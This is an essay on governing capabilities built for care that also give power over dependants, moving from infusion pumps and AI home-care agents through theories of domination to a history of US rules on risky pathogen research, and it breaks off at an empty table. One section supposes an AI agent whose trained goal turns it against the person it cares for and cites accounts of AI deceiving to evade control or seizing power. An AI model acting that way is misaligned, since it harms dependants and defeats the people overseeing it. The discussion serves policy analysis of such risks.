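# Governing capabilities built for care that also give power over the people cared for

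## How can a capability for care give power over people?

Many tools and services that people build to look after one another also give the carer power over the person in care. A hospital infusion pump, for example, pushes a drug such as morphine into a patient's vein at a rate set by a nurse. At one rate the drug dulls pain. At higher rates it makes the patient drowsy, then unconscious, and eventually stops their breathing. Anyone who can use the pump to relieve pain can therefore also use it to sedate. A maximum rate built into the pump helps, but patients differ so much in their tolerance of opioids that a limit low enough to protect all of them would leave some in agony.

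Water engineers are in a similar position with a town. So is anyone who manages a frail person's home, where the lock that stops a confused man from wandering at night can also keep him in by day. The patient, the townspeople and the confused man are all dependants, meaning people who rely on a carer, service or system for something they cannot easily do without or replace. Increasingly, the carer may be an AI system. Life scientists, their funders and governments have argued for fifty years about which useful but dangerous work to restrict. Their experience is an obvious source of guidance, but whether it applies here depends a good deal on the kind of power involved.

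### Access, competence and dependence

The power that comes from caring for someone has three parts: the carer's access, the carer's competence, and the dependence of the person cared for. Access is what a person or system is able and permitted to use, such as records, drugs, doors, valves, accounts and messages. Competence is what they know how to do, whether or not they are permitted to do it.

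This power depends on access, skill and the patient's lack of alternatives, and it shrinks if any one of them is removed. A malicious pharmacologist at the bedside can do little with a drug pump whose keypad is locked. An untrained visitor who can use the keypad might kill the patient by accident but could not hold her at a chosen depth of sedation for a week. A threat to stop the drip loses most of its force if the patient has another source of relief, such as tablets in her own drawer or a second clinician she can call.

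The importance of each ingredient varies from case to case. Cutting someone off takes almost no competence, since it can be as simple as pulling a plug, but steering someone through small changes of dose or well-chosen half-truths takes a lot. Dependence matters most for threats and withdrawal. It matters much less for direct force, because a patient who keeps her own supply of tablets can still be drugged through the line in her arm. Reducing any of the ingredients also takes away some care. For example, a nurse who cannot unlock the pump at three in the morning cannot treat pain that breaks through then.

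Dependence also tends to grow when care goes well. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, point out that relying on an AI system for something critical itself creates a high-stakes situation, because the system's faults can now hurt the people who rely on it. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, gives a darker example from E. M. Forster's 1909 story "The Machine Stops", in which a Machine feeds, houses and medicates people in solitary rooms and leaves them unable to care for one another or live without it. For Christian, real care includes preparing people to stop needing it. This standard works well for raising children but, as Christian concedes, is harder to apply in a hospice.

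### Strangers and the people served

Writers on technology call things like the pump "dual use". In the older sense, found in US export rules, the phrase describes goods with both commercial and military or weapons-proliferation applications. In the life sciences, it has come to mean capable of serving both a beneficial and a harmful purpose, whoever the user is. The pump is dual use only in this broader sense.

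The broader sense still covers two different harms. A pathogen that escapes from a laboratory, or that someone releases, harms strangers who did not agree to the research and whom nobody can name in advance. Excessive sedation harms a patient the capability was meant to serve, and she probably agreed to the drug. A US executive order on AI from October 2023, since revoked, shows that officials have mostly had the first harm in mind. It described "dual-use foundation models" by their performance at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. It gave three examples, none of which singles out the person in the system's care: helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception.

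This difference changes what a restriction does. Stopping a dangerous experiment protects strangers, though it sets back science somewhat and perhaps harms future patients. Taking away the pump protects the patient from the harm it could do but leaves her in pain, so the restriction both helps and hurts the same person. Outright prohibition is therefore seldom attractive, and the practical questions become who may set the pump's rate and who checks them. Some cases fit both categories. Poisoning a water supply harms the people it serves, but by the thousand, and an anaesthetic can be taken out of the ward and used as a weapon.

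### Intruder, operator, machine

Suppose an AI agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out tasks in several steps, controls the heating, locks, pill dispenser and phone in an old woman's home. Three parties could use it against her.

An intruder could break in and take over the controls. Because an intruder has to steal access, ordinary computer security is the main defence. The organisation that runs the system, or a relative who pays for it, could also use the controls against her. Security can't prevent this, because the operator has access by right, so contracts, inspection, law and her freedom to leave have to protect her instead. The AI system itself could also act against her, even if everyone else behaves well, because its training left it with a goal that conflicts with hers. Neither security nor honest operators would prevent that. The remedies are to test the system, limit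 what it can control, monitor it and keep the means to switch it off.

The intruder and the operator are both people misusing an AI system, while in the last case the danger comes from the system itself. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales makes the same distinction for a whole society, between humans who use AI to seize power and AI systems that seize it themselves. Bales adds a third possibility, with no wrongdoer, in which so many AI systems operate in so many places that people can no longer understand or shape what happens.

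### Why a kind master still dominates

All three parties do something to the old woman. The Princeton philosopher Philip Pettit, who has worked on this kind of power since *Freedom as Antipower* (1996), argues that she may have a complaint even before anyone does.

In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one agent interferes with another's choice by removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A carer can lock the door, withhold a meal as a penalty for going out, lie about what the tablets are for, or hint that the visits may stop. An agent dominates a person in a choice when it has the power to interfere in that choice at will, or more or less at will, even if it never does so. The traditional word for such power is "arbitrary", which Pettit reads as "unchecked" rather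 than as a moral judgment of how anyone uses it.

The model case comes from Rome, where a slave whose master let them do as they pleased still acted by permission. Pettit's modern version is an employer who could fire staff for their political opinions but lets them speak freely at election time. The staff have this freedom only while the employer remains willing to allow it. Even if Torvald in Ibsen's *A Doll's House* wished his wife Nora nothing but good and regretted the power that the law gives him, she would still live at his discretion. In another of Pettit's examples, which comes close to care, lifeguards would dominate the bathers on their beach if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

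Pettit tolerates traces of such power, but has a serious objection when it reaches the basic liberties, the choices that matter for a decent life in a given society, such as managing one's own affairs, seeing other people or moving house. People have enough protection when they can look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Law has to define these liberties, but social norms and the prospect of disgrace can help protect them. The remedy is therefore usually to check the power rather than abolish it. The nurse still sets the rate, but can no longer do so at will, because of a second signature, a log and a complaints office.

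It is less clear whether an AI system could be a master in this sense. Pettit counts as an agent any system that can reliably bring about a goal across varying circumstances, guided by its representations of those circumstances. An AI agent running a household would seem to qualify. But a dominator must also be aware of its power, since someone who doesn't know they have a means of control cannot use it. That reasoning arguably requires usable information, not consciousness. Even if an AI system could not be a master, the organisation behind it could, because Pettit holds that collective bodies can dominate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes a current version of the dispute, in which an algorithm decides the hours and dismissals of warehouse and delivery workers, who typically have no way to contest it. Some theorists say that systems themselves can dominate,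 while Pettit's school replies that people dominate through them.

An obvious objection is that power nobody abuses does no wrong. Niko Kolodny presses it in *The Pecking Order* (2023), a book that Pettit answers at length. Kolodny calls the republican view "possibilism", meaning a complaint about a possible world where the other person treats you badly, when we should be concerned with the actual one. He adds that the complaint would never end, because any crowd of people could band together against you, so on this view everyone is dominated all the time. Philosophers call this the problem of "cheap domination", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. It is a real problem, because an unavoidable feature of social life is hard to call an injustice.

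Pettit replies by distinguishing what an existing agent can do from the possibility that such an agent might appear. The night nurse who knows the keypad code already has power over the patient, while a passer-by who might one day train as a nurse does not. The company that runs the old woman's home also has such power. An intruder who has not yet broken in does not, and neither does a crowd that has not organised and does not know that it could. Pettit grants that the likelihood of abuse matters in every case, but the nurse's power gives the patient a second reason for concern, however unlikely abuse is. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, also give probability a role, saying that institutions should use it to make people's protection as secure as they can.

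The reply works better for the case of the crowd than for the case of the nurse. Someone who thinks that only treatment matters will still ask why the second ground matters if the nurse would never turn up the rate, and here Pettit relies on the reader's reaction to the contented slave. In care, there is at least a practical answer, because nobody can certify in advance that a carer will stay kind or that the next one will be kind.

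Other philosophers accept the idea but narrow it. Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, argues that a mere capacity to interfere is far too broad a test. Icardi (2025), in *Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination*, defends Gädeke's alternative, that the capacity counts as domination only when it rests on a lasting, structural asymmetry of power. Pettit thinks a mugger does dominate, for as long as the opportunity lasts. Bales borrows the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides training and positions with the team's consent and for the players' good, without disempowering anyone. Kolodny, too, allows that inequalities of power are less bad when they are brief, limited in scope or easy to leave. On these views, two hours under a surgeon's anaesthetic is a mild case, while years in a care home with no vacancy anywhere else is a serious one, and Pettit would still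 agree. However, Kolodny's theory covers only relations between natural persons, so it would not count an AI system as anyone's superior.

### A formal model of assistance

Pettit defines objectionable power but does not describe good help. London and Heidari try to define good help mathematically, building on the capability approach of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, who judge a person's situation by what that person is really able to do and be.

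Take a person $i$ with resources $\vec{x}_i$ (money, books, perhaps an AI system), personal characteristics $\vec{c}_i$ (eyesight, strength, literacy) and a society with conditions $\vec{s}_i$ (roads, libraries, customs). A pattern of use $f$ turns these into a set of "functionings", such as reading, cooking or living at home:

$$\vec{b}_i = f(\vec{x}_i;\, \vec{s}_i, \vec{c}_i)$$

The person's freedom, $Q_i$, is the collection of all the functioning vectors they could reach by choosing among the resources and patterns of use open to them. Their real freedom, $Q_i^*$, is the part of it that keeps them at or above a minimum $\vec{\theta}_i$ on every basic capability, where $r$ measures access to such things as bodily health, affiliation and control over one's environment:

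$$Q_i^* = \{\vec{b}_i \in Q_i : r(\vec{b}_i) \succeq \vec{\theta}_i\}$$

A function $v_i$ then rates each way of living by the person's own considered values, giving a separate score for each life goal with no common scale between goals. The best lives open to them, $M(Q_i, v_i)$, are those for which no available alternative does at least as well on every goal and better on one. London and Heidari distinguish $v_i$ from passing preferences, $u_i$. The distinction matters because a machine that learns what people want by watching them would, as Christian observes, help a compulsive gambler keep gambling.

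An interaction with the person is permissible only if it meets two conditions, where a prime marks the situation afterwards:

$$Q_i^{*\prime} \neq \emptyset$$

$$M(Q_i, v_i) \subseteq \{\vec{b} : \text{some } \vec{a} \in Q_i' \text{ has } v_i(\vec{a}) \succeq v_i(\vec{b})\}$$

The person must keep at least one way of living above all the minimums, and for each of their best lives, they must keep one that is at least as good by their own judgment. The first requirement is weak alone, since a resident left with one tolerable routine would satisfy it. The second provides most of the protection, because it forbids a carer from closing off options that matter to the person while still letting the carer close off others.

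Something counts as assistance only if it improves a person's real freedom, or improves at least one of their best lives without worsening any of the others. A voice-controlled speaker that saves someone from reaching for a phone is a trivial benefit for most people. A system that plans meals and shopping for someone in early cognitive decline is assistance, because it lets them keep cooking for friends.

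London and Heidari's example of a monitor in an older person's home shows how their model distinguishes help from what only resembles it. Suppose a son worries about his mother's safety and installs a monitor that reports to him, although she would rather have privacy. Under the model, this is paternalism, which is excusable only if he knows what she would choose on her considered values, she is unaware of a fact that would change her choice, he cannot tell her in time, and the burden on her does not outweigh the risk. A friend who drags you off the wrong train as the doors close meets these conditions. The son does not, because he had time to ask her. If the mother had set up a filter to block scam calls, knowing that she might fall for one, that restriction would be acceptable.

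The son may also be guilty of other wrongs, depending on his motives and methods. He coerces her if he threatens to withdraw money or help unless she accepts the monitor, and has no independent right to withdraw it. He deceives her if he hides how much the monitor records. It is exploitation if the purpose is someone else's material gain. London and Heidari treat domination as the general form, in which he has enough control over her information or circumstances that she does what he wants regardless of her own values.

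That definition fits poorly with Pettit's. A daughter who could lock her mother's doors from a phone but never does so has removed nothing from $Q_i$. Both conditions hold, yet Pettit would call the mother dominated. London and Heidari's wording about what happens when the stronger party wants something might cover this case, but they go on to describe a dominator who uses the power. Changing the minimums could fix this. Nussbaum's list includes control over one's environment, and its threshold could be set so that a person falls below it whenever someone else has unchecked power to take that control away.

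The model has a larger gap. For simplicity, it covers only adults who are competent to make their own decisions, which leaves out many of the people who depend on carers most. For people who can't make their own decisions, London and Heidari point to the "substituted judgment" standard, under which a proxy should decide as the person would have decided. They trace this standard, one of several legal limits on human carers, to 1860 in English law. Proxies find it hard to know what the person would have decided, and an AI system working from a few months of observed behaviour would have the same trouble. London and Heidari also warn against turning their criteria into code that automatically certifies a system's compliance.

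## What tests decided which life science work to restrict?

Since 1975, biologists and their funders have also had to choose between automatic checks and human judgement. A list of dangerous organisms is easy to apply but misses dangers its drafters didn't foresee. Experts can catch some of those, but a scientist planning an experiment may not know what they will decide. US policy has moved back and forth between the two approaches, and most of its tests were written to fix problems with earlier ones.

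### Containment to match the risk

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it in bacteria. Nobody knew whether the new organisms could cause disease or spread outside the laboratory. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences called for a pause in some of this work, and the following February scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide how to resume it.

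Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975), in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, set out the rule they agreed on. A scientist estimates how dangerous an experiment might be, then chooses one of four levels of containment to match. At the lowest level, laboratory coats and a ban on eating at the bench were enough. The highest required air locks, showers on the way out and treatment of the exhaust air. Genes that bacteria already swap in nature could stay at the bottom. DNA from primates, which might hide viruses able to infect people, called for the third level, and also for host bacteria too feeble to grow outside the laboratory. Giving a known human pathogen resistance to a useful antibiotic required the third or fourth level, depending on how virulent the pathogen was. (Nearly every later test covers some version of that last experiment, so it makes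 a convenient comparison.)

Scientists had to defer an experiment when no available containment matched its risk. These experiments included cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms, cloning toxin genes, and growing more than ten litres of anything engineered to make a potentially harmful product. Everything else could go ahead, so Asilomar mostly set conditions on experiments and seldom blocked them. The participants admitted that their first estimates of risk would be intuitive and expected to revise them. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this approach into guidelines in 1976 and did not propose a replacement until August 2026 (NIH, 2026). The replacement would extend the guidelines to all biohazards.

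Containment protects the public from the mistakes of well-meaning scientists, but it does much less to stop a scientist with lab access who wants to take material out.

### Lists of agents and lists of experiments

In 1995 an American microbiologist lied to a supplier to obtain three vials of plague bacteria, and was convicted of mail and wire fraud. Congress was alarmed at how easily people could buy such organisms legally. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, which grew out of the case, a 1996 law ordered the health department to list dangerous agents and control their transfer. Congress tightened the rules after the anthrax attacks of 2001 killed five people.

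The resulting test depends first on whether the organism or toxin is on a list of 63 entries, from smallpox to the poison ricin. If it is, the laboratory must register and accept inspections, and each person who handles the agent must pass a security assessment by the FBI. These requirements don't apply to unlisted agents. Since 2012, the list has had a top tier for the agents most open to deliberate misuse. In 2024 the programme had 230 registered organisations and carried out 196 inspections. Violators can lose their registration or face civil penalties or prosecution. A few experiments also need specific approval from the health department. Under the eCFR's *Restricted experiments*, these include some that give a listed agent a drug resistance it is not known to acquire naturally.

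The programme reports that no registered laboratory has had a confirmed theft since 2003, and that nobody outside these laboratories has fallen ill because of their work. That is a good record, but it doesn't cover unregistered laboratories.

Licensing controls who may hold a dangerous organism. It does little about a harmless organism that an experiment makes dangerous, or about a published method, which travels without a licence. A committee of the US National Research Council under the geneticist Gerald Fink therefore proposed in 2004 to look at the experiment instead. Its report, *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, picked out seven "experiments of concern", which would:

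1. show how to make a vaccine ineffective;
2. give resistance to useful antibiotics or antiviral drugs;
3. make a pathogen more virulent, or a harmless microbe virulent;
4. make a pathogen spread more easily;
5. change the range of hosts it infects;
6. help it evade diagnosis or detection;
7. help someone turn an agent or toxin into a weapon.

Fink's committee wanted local biosafety committees, which already existed because of the NIH guidelines, to discuss any experiment on the list before it began. The discussion could well end in approval. Fink's committee also wanted a national board to advise the local ones, and the government soon created the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). The seven categories on the list were too broad, because read literally they cover a good deal of routine microbiology, including the common practice of adding a resistance gene to bacteria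 to identify those that have taken up new DNA.

In 2012 the government narrowed the test by combining both kinds of list. Its policy on dual-use research of concern (DURC) applied only when a project used one of 15 named agents and toxins and also aimed at one of seven named effects. Reviewers then asked whether someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat to public health, farming, the environment or national security. The National Academies' *Governance of Dual Use Research in the Life Sciences* (2018) reproduces this question. The seven effects were close to Fink's, but the list dropped weaponisation as a separate item and added making a host population more susceptible and recreating an extinct agent. The scientist first judged whether a project qualified, the institution reviewed that judgement, and if the project qualified they agreed on a plan to reduce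 the risk.

This policy required a review if a laboratory wanted to make plague resistant to an antibiotic, but not if it wanted to do the same to tuberculosis, which was not among the 15 agents and toxins covered.

### Judging the pathogen that results

Lists of starting materials have another weakness, which is that an unlisted virus can become more dangerous in the laboratory than a listed one. The list of 15 did not include the SARS or MERS coronaviruses. In October 2014, after a dispute over bird flu experiments and some unrelated laboratory accidents, the White House stopped funding certain work on influenza, SARS and MERS while it looked for a better test.

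Much of the argument used the phrase "gain of function", which covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger trait, however harmless. In 2016 the NSABB proposed the term "gain-of-function research of concern" for a small subset, defined by an experiment's possible result and no longer by the organism the scientist began with. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, explains that the subset consisted of experiments that could produce a pathogen able both to spread readily among people and to make them severely ill.

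The P3CO rules of 2017 turned that idea into a procedure for funders. (The initials stand for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight".) An agency that expected a proposal to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen of this kind had to refer it to its parent department. The rules left out strains found in nature, and also surveillance and vaccine development. At the Department of Health and Human Services, a panel then applied eight criteria:

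- independent experts had found the science sound;
- the pathogen was a credible source of a future human pandemic;
- the benefits to society justified the risks;
- no equally effective method was safer;
- the laboratory could do the work safely and respond to accidents;
- the scientists would communicate the results responsibly;
- the funding arrangement allowed continuing oversight;
- the work was ethically justifiable.

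The fourth test made P3CO unusually demanding, because a project whose benefits justified its risks could still fail if a computer model or a weakened virus would answer the same question.

In practice, this review applied to few people. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) found that only the health department had set one up. GAO asked the department in 2023 to standardise the terms it used to identify these proposals, but the department had not done so by December 2025. The definition was also too narrow. It would probably have missed the drug-resistant plague, since resistance makes a disease harder to treat but not more contagious. Zimmer and Mueller (2022), reporting while the NSABB was reconsidering the rules, noted that Covid has a low fatality rate but devastated the world because it spread so easily.

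The May 2024 policy merged the two approaches. One category kept DURC's pairing of agents with experiments but, according to ASCP's *White House Announces Tighter Regulations For Research On Dangerous Microbes And Toxins* (2024), replaced the short list with broad groups of pathogens. The other replaced P3CO and covered "pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential", a term that, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, replaced the vaguer "gain of function". This category now included pathogens that cause moderate disease, provided they could spread widely. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had pressed for tighter rules for more than a decade, gave the policy an A minus and told Zimmer and Mueller (2024) that it was "a lot clearer and more specific in many ways". The policy was due to take effect in May 2025, but President Trump ordered a replacement that month.

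### The policy of 20 July 2026

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaces the DURC, P3CO and 2024 policies and leaves select agent licensing in place. It also bans funding for any life science research in "countries of concern". Its treatment of "dangerous gain-of-function research" is the most relevant part here.

A scientist applying the policy begins with the material. It covers any microorganism, infectious material or biological toxin that can harm a living thing, or spoil food, water or materials. Bread mould qualifies. The next step is to ask whether the work could have any of seven outcomes:

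1. making the agent more harmful, which includes creating "mirror" organisms, hypothetical microbes built from mirror images of life's usual molecules;
2. disrupting a useful immune response or the effect of a vaccine;
3. making the agent resist useful treatments, or evade detection;
4. making it more stable, more contagious or easier to disperse;
5. changing which species or tissues it infects;
6. making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
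7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

These effects repeat the DURC effects of 2012 almost word for word, but they are no longer limited to 15 agents. They now cover drug-resistant tuberculosis as well as drug-resistant plague. They also cover adapting a human virus to grow in mice, a standard way to study such viruses. Nearly all the narrowing therefore has to come from a second condition, that the work must also be able to cause "significant negative societal consequences".

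The policy sorts projects that meet both conditions into two groups by how likely the outcome is. If the research seeks one of the seven outcomes, achieves it or has a "substantial risk" of achieving it, no federal agency may pay for it. If the research "could potentially" lead to one, an agency may pay for it after an outside review. The policy equates potential with a likelihood that relevant experts would consider non-trivial, but it does not define "substantial", so a project with a one-in-twenty chance of making a virus more contagious could be placed in either group.

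Before applying for funding, the scientist must sign a statement saying whether the project belongs in either group. If it might, the scientist and an institutional committee of at least five experts write an initial analysis of risks and benefits. If the agency is interested, they add a full assessment and a plan for reducing the risk, and the file goes to a single federal review body. That body should make its recommendation within 90 days, or 30 days in a declared emergency or a matter critical to national security. The agency then decides. The funding agencies set up the review body, and officials sit on it alongside outside specialists, so although officials call it "independent" and "third-party", it is independent only of the agency that wants to fund the project.

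The reviewers have a narrower job than the P3CO panel had. They must make sure that the project is not dangerous gain-of-function research, and the plan they review must include changes to the experiment that guarantee this. The reviewers and the applicant alter the experiment itself until it is no longer risky enough to ban, whereas the scientists at Asilomar put barriers around a risky experiment.

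If funded work starts to move towards a banned outcome, the scientist must stop at once and report it within 24 hours. Each year the review body may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their projects fall outside the rules. A scientist or institution that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. Every grant must also make compliance "material" to payment, a term from the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue people who obtain its money through false statements. A scientist who carelessly signs a false declaration could therefore be sued as well as lose the grant.

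Purely computational work is exempt unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. A team may write and run software that designs a new virus, but the ban applies once a proposal includes plans to make the virus. This exemption is hard to reconcile with the policy's account of harm, which includes "an information hazard", meaning knowledge that could do damage if it spread, as a working design could. The White House has promised a group to monitor the overlap of AI and biology, and separate controls apply to some biological AI models.

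The review body was due by 18 October 2026 and the agencies' guidance by 17 November, although the policy gives the agencies 180 days in its opening section and 120 in a later one. In late November, Harvard Medical School's *Regulatory and Policy Changes* still listed no NIH guidance, and the work that NIH had suspended in 2025 remained on hold.

### A ban with a footnote

The policy opens by stating that some research should not happen "in any circumstance", and its main table marks dangerous gain-of-function research as "prohibited". This flat ban is inconsistent with a footnote to the definition, which says that some research will contribute to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, and that "this potential positive benefit should be weighed" against the harm to society.

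A laboratory might plan to breed influenza viruses that escape a new vaccine, to learn whether the vaccine will still work after the virus mutates. This is the second outcome on the list. On one reading, the footnote is part of the definition, so the benefit of a better vaccine is weighed against the harm, and a large enough benefit means the project is not "dangerous" research. On the other reading, the footnote only guides reviewers of borderline work, and a project meant to breed escaping viruses with serious potential consequences is banned however useful it may be.

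The text gives some support to both readings. The definition of societal consequences mentions only damage and does not provide for subtracting benefits. The 2012 policy excused work on immunity that had a "clinical or agricultural justification", and the 2026 policy drops those words. But it attaches the footnote to the definition itself, in both places where the definition appears. The government's own summary, ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), also describes the banned work as posing the highest risks "without commensurate benefits". The first reading seems better. But if it is right, the ban results from a cost-benefit judgement, and it differs from P3CO mainly in who makes that judgement first and what happens to them if they get it wrong.

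The applicant first decides whether the rules cover a project. A virologist who sincerely believes that the vaccine justifies the experiment can sign a statement that the project is outside the rules, and nobody will check further unless the agency objects or an auditor picks the file. A more cautious colleague who declares the same project may lose the funding. With five years of exclusion at stake, most laboratories would probably be cautious or drop the idea.

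There is also no settled way to weigh the risks against the benefits. The Congressional Research Service reports that some researchers doubt whether anyone can reliably compare them for such work, because data on laboratory accidents are scattered and the benefits lie in the future. Others reply that engineers and regulators routinely make such comparisons with incomplete data. GAO found no broad agreement on how far this kind of research has led directly to vaccines or treatments, which are the benefits people are supposed to count under the footnote.

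The government's summary calls the policy a "single, clear standard". Lipsitch, who had liked the 2024 version, disagrees, saying in the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* that the results could range from "too permissive to too restrictive". The immunologist Gigi Gronvall goes further in 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), calling the policy an attempt to chill all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology, in a statement covered in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, objects that the banned categories are broad enough to weaken the response to future outbreaks. These scientists all have a professional interest in the matter, but Lipsitch's complaint about vagueness is hard to attribute to self-interest because he has spent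 years arguing for stricter control.

### The tests side by side

| Test | List or judgement | Who decides | Who is bound | Whose harm counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 1975 | Judgement, guided by the source of the DNA | The scientist, then national bodies | Nobody at first; later, institutions with NIH money | Laboratory workers, the public, other species |
| Select agents, 1996 | List of agents | Health and agriculture departments, with the FBI | Everyone in the US | People, animals and plants exposed to the agent |
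| Fink report, 2004 | List of experiments | Local committees, with national advice | Nobody; it was a recommendation | Victims of a biological attack |
| DURC, 2012 | Two lists, then judgement | Scientist, institution and funder | Recipients of federal money | Public health, farming, environment, security |
| P3CO, 2017 | Judgement of the resulting pathogen | A departmental panel | Applicants to the health department | Populations facing a pandemic |
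| 2024 policy | Lists for one category, judgement for the other | Institution and funder, with departmental review of the riskiest work | Recipients of federal money | Public health, health systems, farming, security |
| 2026 policy | List of outcomes, then judgement of severity | Scientist, institution, funder and a federal body | Recipients of federal money | Society's "critical areas or systems" |

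At the National Academies workshop, the law professor Alta Charo described a spectrum of regulation. At one end, regulators presume a technology safe until something signals a hazard. At the other, they presume it dangerous until someone proves it safe. Case-by-case review lies between. Select agent licensing combines both ends, treating listed organisms as dangerous and unlisted ones as safe. This makes it predictable, but it fails whenever something dangerous is missing from the list. The later tests moved towards case-by-case review, which created uncertainty for anyone planning an experiment.

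Most of the tests also rely on scientists to report their own work. Scientists know their experiments best, but wanting the grant gives them a reason not to report. P3CO moved the final judgement up to a department, but the information still came from the scientists. The 2026 audits are the first serious attempt to check the cases that nobody reported.

The select agent rules are the only ones in the table that bind everyone, because only they rest on a statute that covers both private and public laboratories. The others are mostly conditions on funding. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) found no general federal law on laboratory safety with enforceable penalties. A 2023 estimate put about a quarter of US research on human pathogens in the private sector. Under the 2026 policy, a university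 that takes federal money must screen all its life science research and report risky projects funded by private donors, but the ban stops only federal funding. The policy strongly encourages companies with no federal money to do the same, and warns that ignoring it may count against a later funding application.

### Harm to systems, not to persons

The life science tests restrict a capability before anyone has misused it, just as Pettit, in his account of domination, objects to a master's power before the master has used it. But Pettit objects to one person's standing control over another, while the tests estimate how much damage might follow and how far it might spread.

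The 2026 policy states this more explicitly than the others. It defines significant negative societal consequences as substantial damage to "one or more critical areas or systems", such as public health, agriculture, the economy, national security and the environment. Its public health example is a surge of hospital admissions large enough to impair the health system, and its economic example is the loss of assets or trade in an important farm commodity. Losses in tourism, hunting and fishing can also combine with other losses to reach the threshold.

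Under this definition, a project is dangerous only if it could damage one of society's systems, so deaths and illness matter through their effect on those systems. An organism, however, counts as a biological agent under the policy if it can cause disease or other harm in even one person.

Older tests came somewhat closer to the individual. Asilomar put laboratory workers first among the people to be protected. The statute behind the select agent list, the U.S. Code's *Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*, directs the health secretary to consider the effect of exposure on human health and allows for the needs of children and other vulnerable groups. But vulnerable there describes people whom a given dose may hurt more than others, not people who depend on whoever controls the dose.

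This way of counting harm makes sense for pandemics, because a virus does most harm by spreading, and its victims have no connection to the laboratory. But it leaves out the kind of harm a carer can do. Someone who used a toxin to keep one patient weak and compliant for a year would fill no extra hospital beds and disturb no markets. Misusing the nurse's morphine pump would have no such effects either, and the pump is not a biological agent in the first place. If the method spread to thousands of wards, the calculation might eventually include damage to the health system, but it would still leave out each patient's loss of any say over what others did to her.

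## What did those reviews allow, refuse and delay?

American reviewers have seldom refused an experiment outright. More often they have asked for changes or delayed the work. The longest delays came from blanket pauses rather than from reviews of individual projects.

### Two bird flu viruses

In 2011 two laboratories each made a bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. The natural virus, H5N1, had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but nearly all of them had caught it from birds, and it rarely spread between people. Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam made three changes to the virus's genes, then passed it from ferret to ferret ten times until it could spread between cages. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team in Wisconsin built a hybrid with one altered gene from H5N1 and seven genes from the much milder virus that caused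 the 2009 pandemic.

NIH had helped to pay for both projects. The government's first DURC policy was still months away, so no federal rule had required anyone to consider in advance how the results could be deliberately misused. The NSABB, the government's biosecurity advisory board, saw the work only when the two papers were ready for *Science* and *Nature*. In December 2011 it advised the journals to print the main conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the experiments. Its members thought the possible harm was unusually large because a virus as deadly as H5N1 and as contagious as ordinary flu could kill millions of people. The board could not censor the papers, but both journals delayed them while the debate continued.

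In January 2012 flu researchers voluntarily halted such experiments for a planned sixty days. The halt lasted until January 2013, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

The board met again at the end of March 2012 to consider revised papers and new data. This time it voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to recommend the same for Fouchier's. One reason was that Fouchier's virus now looked less frightening, because it had not killed any of the ferrets that caught it through the air, which the first version had left unclear. Flu specialists had also argued that if they knew the mutations, they could look for them in wild and farmed birds. And the government had found no workable way to limit the missing details to people with a good reason to see them, partly because of export controls and freedom of information law. One of the dissenters,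 the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained afterwards that officials had arranged the meeting to get that result. Both papers were out in full by the end of June.

The board became involved too late to do much about the viruses, which were already stored in freezers. It could only advise on a text that editors, referees and colleagues had already read.

### Stopping the money

The funding pause of October 2014 came earlier in the process and applied to flu, SARS and MERS experiments if agencies could reasonably expect them to make the viruses more dangerous or more contagious in mammals. It lasted until December 2017, when the health department issued the P3CO rules. Klotz and Koblentz, two biosecurity specialists, describe those rules as ending a period that began with the ferret experiments six years earlier.

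Some projects clearly fell under the pause, and their scientists had to spend their funding on other work. It was harder to tell whether the pause covered others. EcoHealth Alliance, a New York research charity, had a five-year grant of $3.1 million that included work with the Wuhan Institute of Virology. In 2016 it told NIH that it planned to use hybrid coronaviruses to infect mice carrying human genes. According to The Intercept (2021), two NIH staff members replied that the experiments "appear to involve research covered under the pause".

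An NIH committee nevertheless let them go ahead, as the campaign group behind U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* reports. NIH attached a condition, in wording that EcoHealth itself had proposed, which required the team to stop if a hybrid grew more than ten times as well as its parent virus. (These viruses were too distantly related to the cause of Covid to have turned into it.)

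The case shows a difficulty with any test based on what an experiment is likely to produce. Someone has to predict the result in advance, and the applicants were again best placed to do so.

### Four projects

Under P3CO, a panel at the health department was supposed to take over the final judgement. ASPR, the department's preparedness office, publishes the panel's whole record on its *Research Reviews* page.

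| Project | Referred | Decision | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
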